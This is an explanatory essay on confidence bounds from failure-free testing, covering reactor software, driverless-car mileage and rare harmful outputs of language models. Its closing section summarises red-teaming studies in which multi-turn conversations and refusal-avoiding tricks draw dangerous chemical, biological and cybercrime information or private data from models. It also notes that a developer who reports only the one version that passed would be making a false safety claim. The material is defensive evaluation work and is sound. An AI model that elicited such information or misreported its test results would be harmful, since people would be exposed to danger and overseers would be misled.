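A system that fails 1.2% of the time has a 2.7% chance of passing the 299 tests for a 1% ceiling. If 99% of the systems sent for testing are like this and the rest never fail, a system that passes has a 73% chance of exceeding the ceiling, although δ is 5%.

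In their introduction, Bishop and colleagues switch from one meaning of confidence to the other. They write that after 4,602 demands without a failure, there is only a 1% probability that the failure probability is greater than one in 1,000. The clean-run formula requires 4,603 demands for 99% confidence. The smaller number comes from a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. The result is a statement of belief only for someone who, before testing, thought it as likely as not that the software fails on more than half of all demands.

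Such a person wouldn't need the worst-case formula, which gives 1.1% for these numbers. A uniform prior followed by n successes gives an average failure probability of 1/(n + 2), or 0.02% here. The worst-case formula is for experts who can state only one bound on the failure probability and their confidence in it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that this kind of confidence is a subjective judgement rather than a frequency. Past records can still inform it, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. The share of approved claims that later proved false is closer to x than δ is, because it counts only claims that people actually made. Applying that share to a new system still requires someone to judge whether the system resembles the old ones.

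The same formula appeared in conformal prediction as ε + δ − εδ, where the average is taken over calibration samples and the result holds regardless of anyone's beliefs. In the Sizewell problem, the average is over the possible failure probabilities of one existing system, weighted by how likely each is believed to be. The result applies to the next demand on the system and changes with further evidence.

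### What the single number cannot do

Under the worst-case belief for Sizewell B, the software fails either once in 10,000 demands or every time. The combined figure of one in 1,000 is the correct probability of failure on the next demand, but it is not one of the two possible failure rates. The difference matters when a calculation involves more than one demand or more than one copy of the system.

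Suppose the operator wants to know the chance of getting through 10,000 demands without a failure. A constant failure probability of one in 1,000 gives 0.999^10,000, or 0.005%. The belief behind that figure gives 0.9991 × 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the single figure for such predictions, because the belief that is worst for one quantity may not be worst for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation directly.

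With redundant systems, the error goes the other way. Suppose a plant installs two copies of the software, and an engineer multiplies one in 1,000 by itself to get one in a million. If the software is bad, both copies are bad, so the probability that both fail on the same demand can be as high as 0.09%, 900 times the engineer's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2007 that cautious values at one stage of an analysis do not necessarily stay cautious at later stages. According to the more optimistic 2011 paper, its figure can simply be plugged into a wider safety case. This is safe when the safety case uses the figure once, but not when several parts of the case are subject to the same doubt.

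### Is the worst case too severe?

The formula assumes that if the expert is wrong, the system fails on every demand. Experts usually expect a lower failure rate than that. In 2007, Bloomfield and colleagues reported an experiment in which twelve experts judged a safety function of a nuclear system. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it fails at most once in 100 demands, and their average estimate of the failure rate was about one in 100. With 90% confidence in that bound, the formula gives a failure rate of 10.9%, about eleven times their average estimate.

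If an expert is sure that y is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the doubt can be assigned to a failure probability of 100y instead of 1. Claiming one in 1,000 from a belief in one in 10,000 then takes 90.9% confidence instead of 99.91%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but call it harder to defend. The expert would need a fallback claim, with evidence that the error stays within that limit even if the safety argument is wrong. The three doubters in the experiment are a reason not to assume that it does.

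Bishop and colleagues concede that the bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone, but argue that evidence of failure-free operation makes it useful. The table above supports this for systems that can be run safely for a while. The result is less reassuring when the first failure could be a disaster, because the bound is high for early demands. Deploying only a few systems at first, which is already common practice, limits how many people face that early risk.

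The doubt x may itself be too high. Experts usually build their confidence from an argument with many steps, and the simplest way to combine the steps is to add up their doubts, as in the union bound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper on arguments that advanced AI systems are safe, describes this method and calls it highly conservative. If ten supporting claims each have 99% confidence, the method gives the conclusion only 90%. To reach the 99.91% in the Sizewell example, each of the ten would need 99.991%.

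Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding doubts but no longer do so in general, because the resulting confidence in the final conclusion is always very low, largely regardless of how good the argument is. They now treat claims differently according to how they are related, so two different kinds of evidence for the same point can raise confidence instead of lowering it. This should reduce x where the evidence is diverse, but the assessor has to judge whether it is.

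### Doubt about independent tests

The term (1 − p)^n, which makes the bound fall so quickly, assumes that the n demands are independent. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when an assessor is not sure of this, using a model with a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every result is the same as the first, so the system passes either every test or none. In that case, a system with a failure probability of one in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

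Real tests can come close to this if they are all unusually easy, or if the program that checks the results misses failures. The classical guarantee also breaks down. When λ is 1, a system with a failure rate above one in 10,000 can have an almost 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so passing more tests does not reduce δ.

Salako and Zhao considered three assessors whose prior beliefs differed but all gave an average failure probability of one in 10,000. Each assessor gave a 5% probability to failures that cluster together and 5% to failures that tend to alternate with successes. Salako and Zhao then calculated the lowest confidence in "at most one in 10,000" that was consistent with these beliefs. At first this confidence nearly matched that of someone who assumes independence. With more failure-free tests it rose more slowly, reached a peak and then fell towards zero. Doubt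 about alternating failures had no visible effect, because a system that fails this way is unlikely to produce a long series of successes.

It seems strange that more successes should reduce confidence, but a simpler example shows the cause. Suppose the assessor thinks there are three possibilities:

- The tests are independent and the system fails once in 20,000 demands, which meets the bound (60%).
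- The tests are independent and the system fails once in 1,000 demands (35%).
- The system fails once in 1,000 demands, but the first test result repeats for ever (5%).

The table compares this assessor with one who moves the last 5% to independent tests of the bad system.

| Clean tests | Confidence in the bound, with 5% doubt about independence | Confidence in the bound, with no such doubt |
|---|---|---|
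| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 46,050 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 7% | over 99.9% |

The first few thousand failure-free tests rule out the possibility that the system is bad and the tests are independent. After that, if the tests are independent, a clean record becomes unlikely even for a good system, which should fail about five times in 100,000 demands. A clean record is much more likely if every test repeats the first result. The clean-run formula requires 46,050 tests for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, but by then this assessor's confidence has dropped to 55%.

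Salako and Zhao conclude that assessors should look for problems in the testing that could make software appear failure-free when it isn't. For example, an assessor could check whether the test demands represent real ones and whether the checking program catches deliberately introduced errors.

The assessor's confidence falls towards zero only if the assessor believes that even a good system has some faults. If the 60% in the example stood for a fault-free system, confidence would rise to 92% and stay there, because an endless series of successes is as likely with a fault-free system as with faulty testing. In preliminary results, Salako and Zhao also find that doubt about independence matters much less when the assessor gives some probability to fault-free software, even after a very large number of tests.

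## Driverless cars: what confidence from failure-free miles means

A protection system can fail only when the reactor needs it, but a driverless car can fail on any mile. Engineers and regulators therefore count miles instead of demands, and compare the cars' record with human drivers'. The best-known such calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), from RAND, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers do.

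### 275 million miles

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads while vehicles covered nearly 3 trillion miles, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as an independent test with the same small probability of a death. The ceiling ε is then 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile, and the clean-run formula gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that distance. Injuries and crashes happen much more often than deaths, so bounding their rates takes less driving, 3.9 million miles for the national rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, the distance for deaths falls to 64 million miles.

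The fleet must drive the 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would do this 5% of the time, and a fleet 20% safer would do it 9% of the time. Kalra and Paddock call the figure a lower bound for this reason, and also calculate distances for cars that do have fatal accidents.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% of its value, at 95% confidence, requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. (The paper uses δ for this 20% error margin.) At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, 32 times the distance for the failure-free run. The resulting interval would be about 0.87 to 1.31 deaths per 100 million miles. Because this includes rates above the human one, it would not show that the cars are at least as safe as people.

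The number of miles needed to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers depends on how much safer they are. If their true death rate is 20% lower, 5 billion miles give an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion give an 80% chance. If it is only 5% lower, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

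### What the fleets have driven since

Driverless taxis now cover such distances. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, it added about 50 million in the last three months of that period. At this pace, a fleet would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months, but would need 44 years to cover 8.8 billion.

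Waymo's total mileage is almost exactly RAND's figure, but the company's headline results combine deaths with serious injuries. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a reduction of 95%. That works out to three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If the human rate is correct, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's rate is at most 13% of it, a reduction of at least 87%.

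The bound on fatal crashes alone is much weaker. It is 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above RAND's limit, if none of the three crashes killed anyone, and 2.86 if all three did. Clubic reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately.

Results for injuries are much firmer. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Clubic reports that the study also found 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the rate for human drivers. Waymo's researchers also published a comparison at 56.7 million miles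 in a peer-reviewed journal, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

### Which human drivers?

These comparisons all depend on the human rate, and the 95% confidence does not cover errors in it. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known, which makes their distances too short. The rate changes over time, and people don't report every crash. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which reduces the failure-free distance required from 275 to 250 million miles.

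The choice of roads matters more. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 67 per 100 million, would look only slightly better than the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in RAND's national figures for human drivers. But the national figure counts injured people rather than crashed cars, includes motorways, and leaves out unreported injuries. Waymo compares itself with human drivers on city streets, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

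Companies that run driverless cars must report even trivial contact, so IIHS researchers read the incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they judged 78% of the incidents too minor for that. The study compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by people, so random variation in the human figures hardly matters, but a different judgement about which incidents people report would change the result.

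When two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics divide that death by the miles of both cars, but a company's record divides it by the miles of its own car alone. Waymo makes this point about injured people, and notes that the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A fleet as safe as the average human driver could therefore appear to have more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes RAND's test stricter than it looks.

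Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Federal crash reports do not include the miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate unless a company releases its mileage.

The clean-run formula also applies only if the car stays the same. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that developers update the software during testing. They fitted models of improving reliability to 51 months of Waymo's records of "disengagements", when a human driver took over. The models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. But these models cannot give high confidence in the latest version of the software, because the last change may have made the car worse. Evidence from older versions counts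 only to the extent that someone can argue the new one is no more dangerous.

### Two readings of 95%

Suppose a fleet with unchanging software has driven 275 million miles without a death. In the classical interpretation, which Kalra and Paddock adopt in a footnote, 95% confidence means that a fleet whose death rate is at or above the human rate would drive that far without a death at most 5% of the time.

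In the Bayesian reading, 95% is the probability that this fleet meets the limit. A regulator who has to license one fleet would probably prefer this number, but it depends on the prior.

The two numbers agree almost perfectly for the uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1. After n clean miles, Bayes' rule gives each value p a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. The total weight is 1/(n + 1), and the weight above ε is (1 − ε)^(n+1)/(n + 1). The probability that the fleet meets the limit is therefore

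1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1).

After n failure-free miles, the classical confidence that the failure rate is at most ε is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian confidence after n miles equals the classical confidence after n + 1, a difference of one mile in 275 million. When deaths occur, the uniform prior also gives the same bound after N miles as Clopper and Pearson's formula gives after N + 1.

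The distinction still matters because this agreement depends on the uniform prior, which few people would defend for a car. Before the first mile, that prior gives the car about one chance in 92 million of being as safe as a human driver. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, 176 million failure-free miles are enough to reach a probability of 95%.

### Half of the passing designs exceed the limit

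Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs for the zero-death test. Five have a fifth of the permitted death rate, and the other 95 have 1.2 times the permitted rate. Each design drives 275 million miles.

A good design causes an average of 0.6 deaths over that distance and has a 55% chance of passing. A bad one causes an average of 3.6 deaths and has a 2.7% chance of passing. On average, 2.7 good designs and 2.6 bad designs pass, so 49% of the passing designs exceed the limit.

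The classical guarantee still holds, but most of the designs were bad to begin with. If the proportions were reversed, with 95 good designs and five bad ones, only about one passing design in 400 would exceed the limit, even though the test and its 95% confidence would be the same.

Doubling the distance to 550 million miles lowers the share of bad designs among those that pass to 4.5%, but 70% of the good designs then fail the test. The bad designs that pass are only slightly worse than the limit, with 1.2 times the permitted rate. If they had twice the permitted rate, they would make up only 8% of the passing designs after 275 million miles.

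### How people read confidence

In this example, a passing design has a 49% chance of exceeding the limit, so a person who takes the classical 95% as the probability that a car is safe will underestimate that risk about tenfold. There is evidence that this misreading is common. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, showed 120 researchers and 442 psychology students a made-up report of a 95% confidence interval and six statements about what it meant. All six were false under the classical definition, including one that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between the two ends, but researchers and students endorsed more than three on average. The researchers hardly did better than students who had not yet studied statistical inference.

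Psychologists disputed what this showed. Miller and Ulrich argued that respondents might have read some of the statements in an unusual but correct way. Hoekstra's group replied that this did not justify the answers. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) objected that the questionnaire contained no correct statement and forced respondents to answer every item, so they repeated the study with two correct statements added. First-year students endorsed correct and incorrect statements equally often, which suggests they were guessing. Master's students favoured the correct statements once the researchers removed answers the students said they would have left blank.

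The criticism casts doubt on whether the number of endorsed statements measures how badly people misunderstand intervals. It is weaker evidence that people understand them. The surveys tested general knowledge of statistics, and no respondent had to decide whether to approve a car.

Public descriptions of driverless-car safety can mislead readers about what confidence means. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), written for the public, describes 275 million miles as the distance needed "to prove with 95% confidence" that a car is reliable enough, but omits the footnote. Waymo says on its website that when an interval excludes zero, "we are 95% confident the result is not due to chance". Strictly, an interval that excludes zero means that such a large difference would be rare if the two crash rates were equal. The error is harmless for an 82% reduction in hundreds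 of crashes, because almost any reasonable prior leads to the same conclusion. For deaths, where there are few events or none, the conclusion can depend on the prior.

### Starting from a partial belief

Nobody knows what share of driverless designs would exceed the limit, so a regulator can't repeat the calculation for the 100 designs. Zhao and colleagues ask the developer only for a goal, which is the death rate the design should achieve, and for the confidence, before road testing begins, that the design achieves it. (The paper uses ε for this goal and p for the claimed limit.) Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, takes the worst prior consistent with this statement, as Bishop and colleagues did for reactor software. Here the worst prior is the one that gives the lowest probability of meeting the limit after the test.

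In one example, the goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, and the developer starts out 90% confident of meeting it. The prior that gives the least confidence after a clean record places that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. Among cars worse than human drivers, those only slightly worse are the hardest to rule out, because they are the most likely to produce a clean record.

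The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for a probability of 95%. Clean miles raise these odds at a rate equal to the difference between the two death rates, so the distance is

n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10^−8 − 1.09 × 10^−10) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. A developer who starts out 10% confident that the car meets the goal needs 476 million miles. The method gives the same figure as RAND when the prior confidence is just under 50%. A developer who is already 95% confident needs no road miles.

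The saving therefore comes entirely from the 90%, so before any road testing a developer would have to persuade a regulator that the car is probably a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this confidence could come from a simple safety system that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They concede that nobody has yet found a way to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. As with reactor software, no number of failure-free miles supports a limit below the stated goal.

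### After one death

Real fleets will eventually have fatal accidents. The table gives the distance a fleet must drive, with no deaths and with one, for 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues report the figures of 69 and 476 million miles, and the others follow from the same formulas. The classical calculation requires the tester to decide in advance to allow for one death.

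| Starting point | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, no prior | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| Uniform prior | 275 million | 435 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 million | 358 million |
| 90% confidence in the goal | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 50% confidence in the goal | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 10% confidence in the goal | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

A single death multiplies the distance the confident developer must drive by 22, because of an assumption that has no effect on clean records. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, because parts such as tyres sometimes fail. After a death, the worst prior moves the 90% probability from the goal to this floor. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone in its first billion miles, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe, and many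 clean miles are needed to outweigh it. If the floor were one death in 10^12 miles, the required distance would fall from 1.56 billion miles to 0.92 billion. An assessor who uses the method after a fatal accident therefore has to justify the floor as carefully as the 90%.

Their published comparison with RAND also overstates how far the approaches differ after a death. For one death and a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, it lists 243 million miles for the classical method and 1.15 billion for the uniform prior. One death in 243 million miles is an observed rate of 0.412, which doesn't give 95% confidence that the true rate is below that limit. For that confidence, Clopper and Pearson's classical bound also requires 1.15 billion miles.

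### A worst case for each question

As Bishop and colleagues warned, the worst prior depends on the question being asked. In 2025, Salako and Muhammad extended the method to the probability that a system will complete a given number of future demands without failure. The assessor can state probabilities for several ranges of the failure rate, and the observed record may include failures. As the ranges narrow, the worst case approaches the result of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a complete prior.

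Their formula for clean records applies to the confident developer's car. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and a regulator wants to know how likely it is to drive another billion without one. The earlier worst prior, which puts the 10% doubt just above the human rate, gives 85%. The lowest probability consistent with the developer's belief is 83%, which comes from putting the doubt at about 0.29 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly a quarter of the human rate.

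A car with this death rate is well within the regulator's limit. It has an 82% chance of completing the first 69 million miles without a death, so the clean record is only weak evidence against this rate. Its chance of completing the next billion miles without a death is only 5%. A car with the human death rate is even less likely to complete that billion, but it would have had a death in the first 69 million miles more than half the time, so the clean record has already removed much of the concern that the car's death rate is as high as the human one.

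## Language models: bounding rare failures before wide use

A language model writes an answer by drawing one word or part of a word at a time at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that models in use handle billions of requests a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. Driverless cars took years to cover the distances in RAND's calculation, but a popular model can receive more requests in its first hour than its developer tried before release.

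### From prompts to a bound

The tester defines a distribution of prompts, usually by writing a program that draws them at random. The program draws N prompts, and the model answers each one. A judge, which can be a person, a word filter or another language model, marks each answer as a failure or not. Clopper and Pearson's formula turns the number of failures into a bound on the failure rate for that distribution.

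Most of the effort goes into defining the distribution of prompts. In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) build theirs from knowledge graphs, which are networks that link, for example, diseases to their symptoms. Their program picks a connected part of the network, writes a question that requires following the links, and adds the text needed to answer it, mixed with irrelevant passages. The program can easily draw a prompt at random, even though there are too many possible prompts to list.

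Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, created a programming language for writing such distributions. In one test, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private information such as email addresses in response to prompts designed to extract it. They write that major companies have already adopted this kind of certification, and cite Amazon.

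### Certifying conversations

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues bound how often a model gives away dangerous information in a conversation where most questions look harmless. They took 68 harmful goals from a public collection, 28 about chemical and biological threats and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, they had other language models write related but less harmful questions, kept 100, and linked those with similar meanings.

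They then defined four distributions over conversations:

- questions drawn at random, sometimes with a known trick for avoiding refusals
- a chain of linked questions
- a chain of linked questions that ends close to the harmful goal
- a chain that moves towards the goal or away from it, depending on whether the model refuses

For each goal and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a conversation failed if any answer in it revealed the harmful information. They computed a two-sided 95% interval from the number of failures. The table gives the median lower and upper ends of these intervals across goals for the chains that end close to the goal.

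| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5% to 24.3% | 30.9% to 59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5% to 45.7% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% to 50.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 43.2% to 71.8% | 53.3% to 80.5% |

One failure in 50 conversations gives an interval of 0.1% to 10.6% for the failure rate, and 16 failures give 19.5% to 46.7%. With no failures, the upper end is still 7.1%. Fifty conversations can therefore show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The highest median lower end was 72.1%, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with random questions and tricks.

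Each interval applies to one model, one goal and one distribution. The study has 1,632 such combinations, so on average about 80 intervals could miss the true rate. A median across goals also doesn't show the rate for the worst goal.

Wang and colleagues also sent the same questions one at a time. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution, the lower end of the interval was more than five percentage points above the success rate of single questions. It was that far above the success rate of scripted five-question conversations in only 22 combinations. They call these comparisons rough, but the results suggest that most of the added risk comes from having a conversation at all.

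The bounds hold for conversations that the program draws at random. An attacker who deliberately looks for failures can find them much more often than random sampling does. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the same approach to measure bias in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, and they state that their certificates describe average behaviour, not the worst case.

### Ten million uses a day

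If a tester draws 10,000 prompts from the right distribution and finds no failures, the clean-run formula bounds the failure rate at 0.03%, or about three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 3,000 failures a day.

The 3,000 is the highest average that the test has not ruled out, so the true average may be far lower. But a test without failures gives little information about rates much lower than the bound. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about 100 times a day in wide use.

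To support a ceiling of one failure a day on average, the tester needs 30 million tests without a failure, or three days' worth of use. A 95% chance of a day without failures requires a failure rate of about five in a billion, which takes 584 million tests without a failure to support. Computers can generate that many answers, but a person or program also has to judge them.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

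Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, get more information from each prompt. They calculate the probability that it produces a particular harmful text, instead of recording whether one answer failed. The model assigns a probability to each successive word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The researchers call the result the prompt's elicitation probability, and they can measure it even when it is one in a million.

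Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, they assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−b),

where c and b are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

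For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10^−6 of producing the harmful text, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the harmful text about once in 60 answers, although no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

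The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the highest value in the test had been 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the same calculation would give one in 340.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make each forecast, then compared it with the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

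The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

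An underestimate is the more dangerous error because it suggests that a release is safe. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The same approach also worked when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that tested for actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues note that a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

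Unlike a binomial bound, the forecast has no δ. The power law may not hold beyond the tested range, and the ten highest values may not belong to the extreme tail. The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and they don't when attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of a million times. A developer can use the forecast to decide where to look for trouble, but it can't replace the 0.03% bound on the failure rate.

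### Looking for rare answers directly

Other researchers try to reduce the number of samples needed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes drawing answers from a distribution in which failures are more common, then correcting for the difference. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1% in the altered distribution and one in a million in the original model, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The average approaches the true failure rate as the number of samples grows, but an estimate from a limited sample can be much too low if the altered distribution rarely produces the failures that contribute most to that rate.

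*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which searches for prompts, often found none that triggered the rarest failures, so its estimate fell to zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They pause generation partway through the answers and move computing time to those that seem more likely to end in a failure.

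These methods produce estimates, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the failure rate for one prompt, with no δ. Its method searches for harmful answers and adds up the model's exact probabilities for them. Any answers it misses could only raise the total, so the search can use unreliable clues without invalidating the bound. An upper bound still requires random sampling.

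### Failures over prompts and over answers

A failure rate can average over two random draws, the prompt and the answer. Suppose model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, while model B always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and never to the others.

| Chance of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| a failure on one answer to a random prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
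| at least one failure in 1,000 answers to the same random prompt | 63% | 0.1% |
| a failure when someone repeats a prompt that has just failed | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10,000 clean answers, from 100 random prompts with 100 answers each | 0.005% | 90% |

A test with one answer per prompt cannot distinguish the two models. With model A, anyone who repeats any prompt enough times will eventually get a harmful answer. With model B, most people never will, but one person who finds a bad prompt can publish it for everyone to use. The developer can block that prompt, but blocking prompts wouldn't help with model A because every prompt can fail.

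*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calculates the risk of at least one harmful answer in k tries as 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the failure rate for one prompt. It warns that testing only the model's most probable answer underestimates this risk. For model A, such a test would find no failures.

The last row of the table shows why testers should count prompts rather than answers. A tester who treats the 10,000 answers as independent would report a ceiling of 0.03% on the failure rate. Model B fails more than three times as often, so if that ceiling were valid, it would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It passes 90% of the time. The 100 answers to one prompt are independent only once the prompt is fixed. The sample contains only 100 random prompts, which support a ceiling of 3% if none of them produces a failure.

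A guarantee can separately bound the failure rate on a prompt and the share of prompts that exceed that rate, as the one-step safety certificates did for states and disturbances. If 472 random prompts each get 100 answers and none fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of prompts have a failure rate above 1%. If more than 1% of prompts were that bad, a random prompt would have more than a 0.63% chance of failing at least once in 100 answers, and the chance of seeing no failures across all 472 prompts would be below 5%. With one answer per prompt, the same claim takes 29,956 prompts but fewer answers in total.

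Nazeri and colleagues correctly object that the forecasts by Jones and colleagues carry no guarantee. Their other criticism, that Jones and colleagues study only the randomness of prompts, is not quite fair, because an elicitation probability is a failure rate over repeated answers to one prompt and so reflects randomness in the answers too.

A bound obtained at one temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, does not apply at another. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt, they found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

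### Reused prompts and repeated attempts

Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts, including six of the 299 in a test. The developer trains the model to answer those six correctly, then runs the same 299 prompts again. If the training corrected only those six, the second run will always show no failures, and the tester will report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The rate is still about 2%, so this bound is wrong every time and the actual confidence is zero.

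A real fix probably also helps with similar prompts, but the tester can't use the old prompts to measure how much. Fresh ones are easier to get from a program that draws prompts than from a fixed benchmark. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a similar precaution for judges. It uses one set of examples to write the judge's instructions, another to choose among them and certify the result, and a third for the final evaluation.

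Testing many versions also weakens the guarantee, even with fresh prompts for each. If 20 versions each fail 1.2% of the time, the chance that at least one passes all 299 tests is 42%. A developer who reports only that version would falsely claim a failure rate below 1%. Dividing the 5% chance of error among the 20 versions fixes this, but requires 597 clean tests per version instead of 299. The number of versions has to include those the developer tested and abandoned.

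*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), on when models should decline to answer, follows both rules. The researchers chose their thresholds on one set of questions and froze them before certifying them on another. They also split δ between two claims. With that split, zero failures in 41 cases gave an upper bound of 7% on one of the two risks.

A strict limit on the error rate can leave few thresholds that can be certified, or none. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model answers a question only when its reported confidence meets a threshold, and otherwise passes the question on. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the researchers could certify a threshold for only three combinations of model and question set. At 10%, after correcting for the number of thresholds tried, they could certify none.

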